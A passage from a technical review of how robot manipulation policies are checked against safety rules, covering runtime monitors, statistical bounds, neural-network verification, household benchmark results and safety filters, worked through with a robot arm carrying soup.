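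Observations can also go missing, repeat, arrive in the wrong order or be corrupted on the way to the monitor. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) presents a logic for working out which rules are immune to which of these faults. Of the two lid formulas, "always (on the table or closed)" judges each step separately, so repeated or swapped observations cannot change the verdict, and a lost observation can hide a violation but not create one. The "until" version depends on order, so if the arm lifts the open jar and closes it one step later, swapping the two observations hides the violation. Corrupted observations can make either formula give a wrong verdict. The framework identifies which errors are possible, but not how often they occur.

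### Statistical bounds on perception error

If the size of perception errors has a known bound, the monitor can allow for it. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, do this with conformal prediction, the method that Thumm and colleagues use for human movement. In simplified form:

1. A neural network estimates from camera images by how much each predicate holds, such as the distance to a pedestrian minus the required distance.
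2. On calibration runs with known true values, a program records how far the network overestimated these margins.
3. The program picks an error q that, for example, 90% of the calibration runs do not exceed.
4. During operation, the monitor subtracts q from each estimate and calculates the robustness of the formula. If the result is positive, it reports "safe", and otherwise "uncertain".

The method works for whole formulas because robustness is calculated from minimums and maximums, and these never change by more than the largest change in their inputs. If every force estimate is within 15 newtons of the truth, the calculated robustness of the contact rule is also within 15 newtons of its true value. A run that appears to satisfy the rule by 20 newtons then satisfies it by at least 5. If the estimates could be off by 25 newtons, the verdict for the same run would be "uncertain".

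A guarantee that covers a whole run is stronger than one that covers a single moment, but in tests of the monitor by Hoxha and colleagues, fewer moments could be certified as safe under it. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, one rule required enough clearance in front of the robot over a short window, and the rule held throughout the tests. The monitor certified 96.7% of moments with a 90% guarantee for a randomly chosen moment, but only 49.8% with a 90% guarantee for all moments of a run together. On recorded traffic, a harder combination of three conditions was true 34% of the time, and the monitor certified 2.6% of moments under the weaker guarantee and none under the stronger one.

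A robot near people needs the guarantee to hold for the whole run, since a failure at any moment can injure someone. Thumm and colleagues set their 99.99% target for each joint and each moment separately, so their predictions as a whole failed far more than 0.01% of the time. They also assume that exactly one person is present throughout.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) evaluates predicates by comparing camera images with reference images, without estimating distances or angles. An image encoder turns each camera image into a vector, and a predicate is true if this vector is close enough to those of the reference images. For "jar closed", an engineer would supply pictures of closed jars. On recordings of physical robots, the predicates matched the true labels in 94.0% of cases on average, compared with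 56.7% for a vision-language model. That model was from 2024 and had only two billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. The method recognised the correct order of events in four of five recordings and failed in the fifth, where different stages of the task looked alike. It may also fail to distinguish a latched lid from an unlatched one, since these may look even more alike.

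Kapoor and colleagues can also use conformal prediction to set the distance threshold so that the monitor rarely misses the condition shown in the reference images. In a simple driving simulation, this raised the share of events detected from 83% to 93% but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. If the reference images show closed jars, the guarantee limits how often the monitor classifies a closed jar as open, but the looser threshold makes it classify more open jars as closed. For the lid rule, the reference images should therefore show open jars.

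*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) addresses a different kind of uncertainty. Its monitor always returns "true" or "false" with a confidence level, even when the run so far leaves the verdict open. The method assumes that the system is a finite Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and that the monitor observes the states correctly, but neither assumption fits a camera watching a glass jar.

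The conformal methods need no model of the system, but they assume exchangeability, which means that the calibration runs and the new run must come from the same conditions, so that their order carries no information. A new kitchen or different lighting can break this assumption. A newly trained policy can also break it, because the arm moves differently and the cameras record different views.

High confidence also requires many calibration runs. A bound that fails in at most one run in ten needs at least nine, and a bound that fails in at most one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999. In each calibration run, someone has to establish the true value of every predicate, for example by using a motion-capture system and a jar with a latch sensor.

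## Checking a learned policy against a specification

Even with perfect sensors, a monitor checks one run at a time, but an engineer needs evidence about future runs before the soup arm starts work. The engineer can try to prove that every possible run satisfies the specification, or run the policy many times and count the violations.

### What a proof would have to cover

For the soup arm, a proof would have to go through these steps:

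1. Describe every possible starting position of the arm, jar, lid, laptop and person.
2. Calculate every image the cameras could produce in those positions.
3. Calculate every chunk of actions the policy could output for those images, whatever random noise it starts from.
4. Calculate every position that could result, including the effects of contact and the person's movements.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the task ends, and check that no sequence of positions violates a rule.

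The developer has an exact description of the policy in the network's weights, but the camera is harder to describe. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that no formula calculates the image of a complex scene from the positions of the things in it. The paper replaces the camera with a second neural network that predicts the image. A proof about the predicted images applies to a real arm only if they match what the camera records, including steam and reflections on the glass.

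Step 4 needs a model of every contact between the fingers and the jar. No equations describe how a person will move, so the proof, like the distance rule, must assume a limit such as a top speed.

Even with all the models in place, the calculation can become too imprecise to be useful. Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach. The exact set usually has an irregular shape, so the program uses a simpler, slightly larger one, and the excess carries over into the next step. The jar tasks of Peng and colleagues last up to 2,000 steps, or 250 chunks of actions. If the program widened the set by 5% with every chunk, an initial uncertainty of 1 millimetre would grow to about 200 metres by the end, and the proof would fail even if the arm were safe.

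A related method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, treats the robot and its surroundings as opponents in a game and calculates the states from which the robot can always avoid harm. The traditional version uses a grid of states. With only ten values for each of a Franka arm's seven joint angles and seven joint speeds, the grid has 100 trillion cells, even without including the jar or the person. Newer versions replace the grid with a neural network, which makes the calculation feasible but the result approximate.

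Researchers can also train a network to act as a barrier function. Training needs no explicit model of the robot, but the learned function may violate the barrier condition at states between those in its training data, so researchers must still prove that it satisfies the condition. Manganaris and colleagues report that methods for propagating sets of states have succeeded mostly on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars, whose models are accurate and deterministic.

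### How large a network can be verified

Verifying the network alone, without the arm or the camera, is a smaller problem. The engineer writes a condition P on the input and a condition Q that describes unwanted outputs. A verifier then searches for an input that satisfies P and leads to an output that satisfies Q. If it proves that none exists, the network produces no unwanted output for any input that satisfies P. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) notes that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. It describes VLAs as far beyond the reach of existing verifiers.

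P is itself hard to write for a policy that works from images. For the lid rule, it would have to describe every image of an open jar as a condition on pixel values. Peng and colleagues gave π0.5 two colour images of 256 by 256 pixels at a time, or 393,216 numbers, and nobody knows how to express "the jar is open" in those numbers. Verifiers usually take one image and allow each pixel to change slightly, so the proof covers one photograph of the jar and its near copies, but not the same jar turned by 20 degrees.

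This is also the standard example in an annual competition for verification tools, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, up from the eight teams that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 benchmarks include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, and a vision transformer, a type of network that VLAs use to process images. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, ran on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

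OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGG-16. A proof that a classifier keeps the same label for slightly altered copies of an image covers one decision, but the soup arm makes hundreds in a row, so the difficulty is greater than the size gap suggests. A new version of the competition's specification language allows a property to refer to several applications of the same network, which a rule about a sequence of actions would need. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

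### Verifying a small module instead

Corsi and colleagues avoid the size problem by splitting the policy in two. A large network, which can be a VLA, processes the images and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network takes these numbers and readings from dedicated safety sensors, and chooses the action. This second network has two layers of 32 units, or roughly 2,000 parameters, which is small enough to verify.

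The proof covers every list of numbers the large network could output. For the soup arm, the property might be that the small network never outputs a motion that lifts the jar when the hinge sensor reads "open". This would hold even if the VLA misclassified an open jar as closed. But the jar would need a hinge sensor, and the engineer would have to define which joint motions count as lifting.

The guarantee is also partly statistical. The verifier labels regions of the input space as safe and, with a chosen confidence, bounds the fraction of their volume where the network is unsafe. But a robot does not visit all inputs equally often. If the bound is 0.1% of the volume and the robot visits some inputs up to 50 times as often as it would under uniform coverage, the guaranteed bound on unsafe time steps rises to 5%.

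Corsi and colleagues tested the design on a two-dimensional toy task, a wheeled robot indoors, and a four-legged robot outdoors. The wheeled robot's safety sensors measured 11 distances to obstacles. A runtime check covered the inputs that the verifier could not certify, and the robots committed no violations. None of the tasks involved manipulation, where a robot must touch objects and a distance reading cannot distinguish a correct grasp from a collision.

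The only way to check a VLA that controls the joints directly is to run it. *LEAP* (2026) observes that an invalid action from such a policy becomes apparent only after the action has failed. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) adds that a VLA has no mechanism for declining to act when it is likely to fail.

### Tests in 1,000 household scenarios

Peng and colleagues built 200 simulated tasks in six families:

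- Clutter (55 tasks): take an object out of crowded tableware, in 26 cases a container of liquid.
- Cabinet (35): open a drawer, put an object inside and close it.
- Lid (30): cover a container before moving it.
- Stack (28): take an object out of a stack without toppling anything.
- Jar (26): close a hinged jar before lifting it.
- Dusty (26): wipe a container, then pour food into it without touching the food.

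Each task has an original version and four variants, which change the target's colour, the wording of the instruction, the position of the objects, or the room. The safety rule stays the same. This makes 1,000 scenarios, and each policy ran every scenario three times with different random seeds. Additional experiments bring the total to more than 23,000 rollouts.

The evaluation covered three VLAs as released and four after fine-tuning on 40 safe demonstrations per task. The table shows the results for the original versions of the tasks.

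| Policy | Completed task | No violation | Touched a task object | Violation, if it touched one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, as released | 0.0% | 83.2% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| π0, as released | 0.7% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 29.6% |
| π0.5, as released | 1.8% | 77.7% | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 9.5% | 62.7% | 88.7% | 42.1% |
| GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned | 19.7% | 72.0% | 87.0% | 32.2% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 32.0% | 76.2% | 95.8% | 24.8% |
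| π0.5, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 82.5% | 83.7% | 20.9% |

The fine-tuned policies sometimes completed tasks unsafely, with violations in between 6% and 21% of their successful rollouts. The fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 completed almost the same number of tasks, but π0 committed violations in 23.8% of all rollouts and π0.5 in 17.5%.

The averages also combine families with very different violation rates. No policy committed a violation in Clutter, which makes up more than a quarter of the rollouts. Without Clutter, the fine-tuned policies violated the rules in 29% to 58% of the rollouts in which they touched a task object, compared with 21% to 42% when it is included.

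Small changes to the instruction or the scene had large effects. In the jar tasks, the fine-tuned π0.5 safely completed 21 of 78 rollouts in the original scenes. It safely completed five when the instruction said "shut" instead of "close" and "move" instead of "carry", and none when the jar and its destination were in a different place on the table.

More demonstrations of the same kind did not always help. In Clutter, increasing them from 8 to 40 per task raised π0.5's safe completions from 64% to 80%. In Cabinet, safe completions stayed below 4% at every number tested. Peng and colleagues suggest that policies may need demonstrations of near-failures and recoveries, which are probably too rare in a dataset of only successful, safe runs.

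### Safety by inaction

The released versions of the VLAs had no violations in 78% to 83% of rollouts (third column of the table), largely because they often did not act. SmolVLA never touched a task object in two-thirds of its rollouts.

The overall violation rate is the product of two factors:

violation rate = share of rollouts with contact × violation rate in those rollouts

A policy's overall violation rate is how often it touches something multiplied by how often it commits a violation once it does. For π0 as released, this is 0.563 × 0.296, or 16.7%. After fine-tuning on safe demonstrations, it is 0.958 × 0.248, or 23.8%. Fine-tuning made violations less likely after contact, but the policy touched something far more often, so the overall rate rose. Someone who looked only at that rate would conclude that fine-tuning had made the policy more dangerous.

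Both figures are useful for the soup arm. The rate after contact measures how well the policy handles the jar, while the overall rate measures how often something goes wrong on the table, which is the risk a person sitting there faces.

Touching an object is still a weak test of whether a policy acts, because a policy that nudges the jar once and then stops counts as engaged and safe. The weakest policies did not reliably do even this. Half of their violations typically occurred within the first 5% of the time remaining after first contact.

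### Putting the rule in the prompt

If a VLA understands instructions, an obvious remedy is to state the rule in its prompt. Peng and colleagues compared prompts, testing each fine-tuned version with the kind of prompt it had trained on. The table gives their detailed results as the share of rollouts without a violation, counting only those in which the policy touched a task object.

| Tasks and policy | No rule | English | LTLf |
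|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, π0.5 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 69.2% |
| Jar, GR00T N1.6 | 51.4% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| Jar, SmolVLA | 30.3% | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| Stack, π0.5 | 69.7% | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| Stack, GR00T N1.6 | 38.3% | 31.3% | 40.5% |
| Stack, SmolVLA | 22.2% | 24.6% | 19.2% |

The formula may have done worse than English in the jar tasks because VLAs learn from text and demonstrations that rarely contain temporal logic. But the gain did not carry over to completed tasks. π0.5 safely completed 21 of 78 jar rollouts with no rule in the prompt, 19 with the English rule, and 11 with the formula. Each jar figure comes from fewer than 80 rollouts, so a 12-point difference for a single model could be chance, although all three models improved.

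Huang and colleagues added safety instructions to the prompt of a GR00T model without retraining it. A short instruction to act safely and slowly reduced task success from 43.9% to 26.4%, and the share of rollouts with a violation from 71.8% to 69.4%. A longer prompt that listed eight kinds of hazard reduced success to 6.9% and violations to 65.1%. The model lost most of its ability to do the task and was only slightly safer. (Elsewhere in the paper, the model with the same name has a success rate of 54.7% and violations in 35.5% of rollouts, so only the comparison between prompts is informative.)

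A rule in the prompt can be worth including, but the policy needs the same tests with it as without it.

### The same tasks on a physical arm

Peng and colleagues also ran three fine-tuned policies on a physical Franka arm, in one Clutter scene and a shortened Cabinet task. On each task, each policy made 30 runs in the original scene and 30 with the target's colour or the position of the objects changed. This gave 360 physical runs, and the same number were made in matching simulations.

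The simulation predicted rates of safe completion well but barely predicted rates of violation. Across the 12 combinations of policy, task and condition, the correlation between simulated and physical rates was 0.88 for safe completion and 0.09 for violations, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

In Clutter, the simulation recorded no violations in 180 runs, while there were 57 on the physical arm in 180 runs. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a human operator judged the physical runs, while the simulated monitor counts an object as dropped only when it is close to the floor. The monitor also recorded no violations in 5,775 Clutter rollouts by policies that often failed at everything else, which suggests that its predicates may be too lenient for that family. Whatever the cause, an engineer who relied on the simulation would have badly underestimated the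 risk.

### What zero violations in n runs show

If a policy breaks a rule in a fraction p of all runs, the probability that it completes n independent runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest violation rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table assumes that each run takes 100 seconds, the time limit of the jar tasks.

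| Runs without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 50 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 8.3 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 35 days |

If a policy commits no violations in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/n. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n. To support a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours at the same confidence level, one arm would have to run continuously for about 340 years without a failure.

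Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to the robustness of STL formulas in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*. If the lowest robustness in N runs is r, then with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, at least a fraction 1 − ε of all runs will have robustness r or more. For example, if the soup arm stays at least 20 newtons below its force limits in 300 runs, we can be 95% confident that it will keep that margin in at least 99% of all runs. The method treats the policy as a black box, so it works for a VLA as well as for the policy they tested on a small mobile robot.

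As with conformal prediction, the test runs must come from the same conditions as later use, and the policy must not change, so the count of runs restarts from zero after any further fine-tuning. The runs must also be independent.

Runs are often less independent than they look. The 78 jar rollouts of each policy come from 26 scenes, each run with three random seeds. If the scene alone determined the outcome, 78 runs without a violation would count as only 26 independent runs, and the bound would be 10.9% instead of 3.8%.

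The bound applies only to the mix of scenes used in testing, and may not hold if that mix changes. Suppose the policy lifts the jar too early whenever steam hides the lid, and never otherwise. If steam hides the lid in one test scene in 1,000, the true violation rate in testing is 0.1%, and a series of 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of containing no violation. In a kitchen where steam hides the lid in one run out of five, the same policy breaks the rule in 20% of runs.

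In the trials on the Franka arm, the fine-tuned π0.5 made 30 runs in the original Clutter scene without a violation, which gives an upper bound of 9.5% on its violation rate in that scene. With the same arm, policy and scoring method, but a change in the target's colour or the objects' positions, it committed violations in 17 of 30 runs (57%). For π0, the same changes raised the number of runs with violations from none to 20.

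Random sampling is also a slow way to find rare failures. Falsification finds them faster by searching for conditions that lower the robustness, for example by moving the jar and the lights. But an engineer can't apply the 3/n bound to these runs, because they are not a random sample. A test programme therefore needs a search to discover failures and random runs from the intended workplace to estimate how often they occur.

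### Violations per opportunity

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies in two simulators. They ran five of them on 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, and all seven on 40 simpler tabletop tasks from LIBERO, with 50 rollouts per task.

The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of triggered events, which are occasions when a rule applies. For example, each grasp triggers the rule about stable grasps once. If one policy drops two objects in 100 grasps and another drops one in 10, the first has more violations but a lower rate, 0.02 against 0.1. A policy cannot improve its rate by doing nothing, because it then triggers few events.

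On RoboCasa365, 29% to 42% of rollouts included at least one violation, depending on the policy. Failed rollouts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones, but successful rollouts had violations too. In tasks such as putting food on plates, successful rollouts had a higher rate than the average of all rollouts, about 0.10 against 0.06, as the arm reached its goal through unsafe contact. The rate of violations per opportunity also rose with task length, from about 0.03 for single actions to 0.075 for the longest tasks.

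### Whether more capable policies are safer

A developer might argue that safety will improve by itself as policies become more capable, since a robot that handles objects well drops fewer of them. The results on LIBERO support this, with a correlation of −0.99 between task success and violations per opportunity across seven policies. Among Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned policies, those with more safe completions also had fewer violations after touching an object.

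On RoboCasa365, the more successful policies tended to commit more violations per opportunity (correlation +0.66). Huang and colleagues conclude that capability and safety are separate and can diverge on complex tasks. However, the correlation is not statistically significant, and with only five policies, the data are also compatible with a true correlation of about −0.5. The data are too weak to establish that capable policies are more dangerous, but they are a reason not to assume that the clear pattern on LIBERO holds elsewhere.

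A comparison of three versions of GR00T N1.5 is more informative, because only the training differed. The success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The mix of violations changed, as the rate for unstable grasps fell from 0.044 to 0.025 and the rate for objects or liquid that missed their container rose from 0.038 to 0.082.

The more successful version still committed about three-quarters fewer violations per completed task. It made fewer failed attempts, so it had 26% fewer opportunities for a violation and committed 26% fewer violations, while completing three times as many tasks. That is an improvement for someone who needs a fixed number of jars closed, but the policy still broke at least one rule in 35.5% of its rollouts.

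The results probably differ partly because training rewards or imitates task completion, so it removes violations that also cause the task to fail. On a simple tabletop, knocking over the target violates the specification and causes the task to fail. In a kitchen, an arm can scrape a cupboard or touch a clean plate with a contaminated gripper and still reach its goal. This explanation does not cover why containment got worse, since a spill often ruins the task too.

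Newer models may behave differently. *LEAP* mentions a test in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, controlled a robot's gripper directly, and neither benchmark includes a model of that kind. Better knowledge of the world could help a policy recognise that an open jar of soup is dangerous to lift, but tests would still have to measure whether it then keeps the jar on the table. The benchmarks would need new tasks to cover the rest of the soup example. None of their specifications concerns a person, so they don't test the contact rule or the distance rule.

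## Safety filters: guaranteeing the rule without verifying the policy

The main alternative to verifying a policy is to add a safety filter that changes or stops any requested motion that could break the contact and distance rules. The engineer then has to verify only the filter, and the proof still holds after the developer retrains the policy. Adding people to a benchmark would only measure how often the policy breaks the rules, not prevent it from breaking them.

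### A stopping path for every step

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, present a filter called SARA shield. On a physical arm, it repeated these steps about 167 times per second:

1. Take the next 6 milliseconds of the motion the policy wants, and append a failsafe path along which the arm brakes to a complete stop.
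2. Calculate every place that each link of the arm could occupy on this combined path, allowing for tracking errors.
3. Calculate every place that each part of the person's body could occupy in the same time, assuming a top speed of 1.6 metres per second in any direction.
4. Check whether the two sets intersect. If they don't, contact is impossible.
5. If they do, check that the arm's kinetic energy is below the limit for that body part and type of contact.
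6. If the combined path passes, execute the next 6 milliseconds of motion. Otherwise, follow the failsafe path that passed in an earlier cycle.

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. The filter then allows each movement only if it has already verified a way for the arm to stop afterwards, so the arm always has a verified stopping path. By induction, this holds for runs of any length, whatever the policy requests. The calculation also stays precise because it looks ahead only to the next stop, usually a fraction of a second away, and not to the end of the task.

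### Clamped and free contact

The energy limit in step 5 depends on whether the arm could clamp the body part against a fixed surface or between two of its own links. SARA shield rules out clamping if the gap is too wide for the body part to fill, or if every point on the link is moving away from the surface. Checking only the nearest point could miss a clamping risk, because a link can turn so that one end moves away from the surface while the other approaches it. If two hands could lie on top of each other, the shield adds their thicknesses.

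Thumm and colleagues use these energy limits for a hand:

| Tool shape | Clamped hand | Free hand |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.49 J |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 2.0 J |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Sheet | 0.11 J | 0.9 J |

The table allows a wedge to hit a free hand with four times the energy allowed for a blunt tool. The blunt limits come from pain thresholds in the ISO standard, while the sharp limits come from experiments on skin damage, so the higher limit doesn't mean that wedges are safer. For a Franka arm of 5.54 kilograms, the limit for an edge against a clamped hand corresponds to a speed of only 0.085 metres per second.

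Thumm and colleagues measured how much the shield slows work down by recording six people doing tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks, and replaying the movements around a simulated arm. With a blunt tool, the arm covered 92.6% of the path it would have covered without a shield. It covered 82.3% if the shield always assumed clamping, 59.2% if it stopped before any possible contact, and 6.8% if it stopped whenever someone came within 1.17 metres of its base. The gain from 82.3% to 92.6% is puzzling, because the printed limits for blunt tools are the same for clamped and free contact.

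### Collision tests and assumptions

For clamped contact, Thumm and colleagues drove the arm into a certified force-measuring device, five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. Because no ISO standard sets force limits for sharp tools, the team calculated the limits from the energy limits and the stiffness of the tissue, which gives about 55 newtons for an edge against a hand. The measurements don't test whether 55 newtons leaves the skin intact. The evidence for that comes from the earlier skin experiments, which used dew claws in place of human skin.

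For free contact, the arm hit pendulums of 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms, and the height of each swing was used to calculate the energy transferred. That energy never exceeded the limit, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 joules. This is weaker evidence, because a pendulum receives all of the arm's energy only if the collision is perfectly elastic and the two masses are equal. One pendulum nearly matched the arm's effective mass of 4.3 kilograms, but Thumm and colleagues suspect that the faster collisions were not fully elastic, so the arm may have carried more energy than they measured. The pendulum tests also didn't measure what a sharp tool does to skin, and they stopped well below the 2.0 joules permitted for a wedge.

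The guarantee also depends on assumptions that may fail at the soup table:

- The system measures the person's position with a known maximum error and delay. The experiments used motion tracking. An ordinary camera may lose sight of a hand behind the jar.
- No body part approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, although ISO 13855 uses 2.0 for a reaching hand.
- The person does not move into the arm in a way that hurts. A 0.6-kilogram hand moving at 1.6 metres per second carries 0.77 joules, which is above the blunt limit even if the arm is standing still.
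- An engineer has described every surface that could clamp someone. This is feasible for a table but harder for a laptop that people move.

SARA shield limits only the force of the initial impact. In the force tests, a separate program with a force sensor reacted within 100 milliseconds to limit the sustained force.

### Braking along the planned path

A safety filter can protect people and still leave the robot unable to do its task. Hu and colleagues observed with AEGIS that a barrier-function filter can push the arm sideways into positions that the policy's demonstrations never covered, where the policy's actions become unreliable.

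Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this with a filter called PACS. They designed it for diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a chunk of actions, as many VLAs do. PACS converts the chunk into one continuous path and uses the same kind of check as SARA shield. It changes only how fast the arm moves along the path, so the arm stays on positions the policy planned. The policy also receives only images and joint angles, so its inputs are much the same whether the arm moves slowly or quickly.

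The PACS experiments used a Franka arm in three tasks, with 30 runs per policy and setting. In the sorting task, the arm put red blocks in a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. In another task, it took a block from a person's moving hand, and in the third, it put a fork with food into a mouth.

| Task and policy | Energy limit if contact is possible | Success without filter | Success with PACS | Time in violation without filter |
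|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 0 J | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 0.265 J free, 0.014 J clamped | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | same | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 0.001 J | 63% | 63% | 85% |

With PACS, none of the 120 runs had a violation. Without it, every run had at least one. A violation here means the arm could have hit the person too hard, not that it did. In the sorting task, the success rate was 43% with a barrier-function filter and 80% with PACS.

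In simulated tests averaged over three tasks, success was 91% with a standard controller. Converting actions into joint paths lowered it to 70%, even with the filter switched off. With PACS braking for a moving object, success was 69% or 72%, depending on whether the rules allowed gentle contact, so braking itself had almost no effect. With the barrier-function filter, success was 4%.

The feeding limit of 0.001 joules is for contact with an eye and corresponds to about 2 centimetres per second for a 5.54-kilogram arm. Römer and colleagues scored this task on a printed face with a hole for the mouth and used a real person only for a demonstration. Like any kinetic energy limit, it doesn't prevent slow pressing. The researchers also chose the limits separately for each task, so the filter never had to determine whether a handover was under way.

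Braking along the path doesn't get the arm past an obstacle that stays put. If the planned path crossed the laptop, the arm would stop in front of it and stay there indefinitely. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) let the filter move the robot off its path and trained the policy to handle the consequences. Without increasing the number of demonstrations, they recorded people completing the task by different routes, such as curved paths and paths offset to the left or right. In tests on a Franka arm with obstacles, this raised the share of runs that were both safe and successful from 0% to as much as 90%.

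### Shrinking actions in joint space

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, designed their filter for objects that rarely move. It works in joint space, where one point represents the angles of all seven joints, and treats each action as a short step from the current point. For each action, X-Safe does the following:

1. It marks out the region that the arm could reach in one step, and tests 1,024 random points in it for collisions in a simulated copy of the scene.
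2. If too many points collide, it cuts off the parts of the region where they lie and tests new points, for up to 12 rounds.
3. Once the region passes a statistical test, X-Safe shortens the requested step in proportion to the free space in that direction. This is called action masking.
4. If no region passes, X-Safe moves the arm towards the centre of the last one, away from the obstacles.

Step 3 keeps the direction the policy chose but slows the arm near obstacles, even when the requested action is safe. In simulation, X-Safe intervened in 54% of time steps.

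The test shows with 99.5% confidence that at most 2% of a region's volume is in collision. This limits the chance of a collision to 2% only if the policy is equally likely to choose any point in the region, which is unlikely for a policy heading straight for an obstacle. Beaudin and colleagues add test points around the intended step to make such collisions easier to detect.

The confidence also falls with every action. The formula bounds the chance that at least one region fails the 2% limit at 0.5% times the number of actions. This bound reaches 4% after eight actions and 100% after 200, so it guarantees nothing about a whole run of about 1,000 actions.

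In simulation, X-Safe did far better than its guarantee requires. Beaudin and colleagues ran 200 episodes in which a Franka arm picked a can out of a cluttered bin. They compared X-Safe with RAIL, an earlier filter that checks reachable sets on a simplified model of the robot.

| Filter | Task success | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% |

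(The paper's text gives 0.02% for X-Safe's collisions.) X-Safe therefore cost 7 percentage points of task success, while RAIL cost 20.

On a physical xArm7 with an obstacle in its usual path, the policy hit something in all 25 runs without a filter and in none of the 25 runs with the X-Safe filter. With the filter, the success rate fell from 52% to 44%, and the average time for successful runs rose from 54 to 97 seconds. In some runs, the policy kept pushing the arm towards the obstacle while the filter moved it back.

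When Beaudin and colleagues replaced the retreat in step 4 with a stop, success in the simulated task fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles. Stopping worked well for Römer and colleagues because people move out of the way, whereas a can in a bin stays where it is. The soup arm would need to brake for the person and steer around the laptop. X-Safe can't yet brake for the person, since Beaudin and colleagues leave people and spilled liquid to future work.

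### When stopping is unsafe

Many filters stop the arm as a last resort. The filter by Park and colleagues triggers an emergency stop if no safe action exists. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists three stop categories from the standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brakes under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 brakes under control and leaves the power on. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, and Svarny and colleagues note that the arm can leave its planned path. The proof for SARA shield covers braking along the planned path, so it would not cover a sudden loss of power.

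Even a controlled stop can spill hot soup. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, tested emergency stops on a Franka arm carrying water in an open cylinder 8 centimetres wide. In one test, a stop planned without accounting for the liquid took 0.72 seconds and tilted the water's surface by 26.4 degrees relative to the container. Their controller, which models the liquid as a pendulum, stopped the arm in 0.99 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.0 degrees. By their formula for a cylinder, the liquid rises about 20 millimetres at the wall in the first case and 3.5 millimetres in the second. Soup 1 centimetre below the rim would spill only in the first case.

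The gentler stop takes 0.27 seconds longer, during which a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers another 43 centimetres, so the arm would have to start braking much earlier. At another point in the motion, both stops took about 0.7 seconds and the gentler one still caused less sloshing, so the filter has to calculate the extra stopping time for each situation. Hynninen and Kyrki also assume that the liquid is level when the stop begins and that the arm may move in any direction. A filter would have to check that this movement doesn't hit the person. Closing the jar first prevents spills, so an arm that follows the lid rule can also brake harder for people.

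Stopping is also the wrong response if the arm has clamped a hand. A stopped arm can keep pressing on the hand, or trap it without pressing. The arm has to withdraw, which requires power, a known direction of escape and room to move. If it is also holding an open jar, withdrawing could spill the soup.

A gripper that opens when it loses power will drop whatever it is holding. *An Overview of Robotic Grippers* (2023) therefore proposes that a gripper should not change state when the power fails. Walking robots have a similar problem because they must support their own weight. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a humanoid needs a controller to keep it balanced during an emergency stop.

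### The four rules

In the table, "enforce" means that the filter can prevent a violation if its sensors and assumptions are correct.

| Rule | What a filter can enforce | What it must sense | Is stopping safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact rule | the impact limit, through energy before contact; sustained force needs a separate reaction | position of each body part, nearby surfaces, shape of the tool or jar | not if the arm has clamped a hand |
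| Distance rule | yes | the person's position, with known error and delay | yes with a closed jar; an open one needs a gentler and earlier stop |
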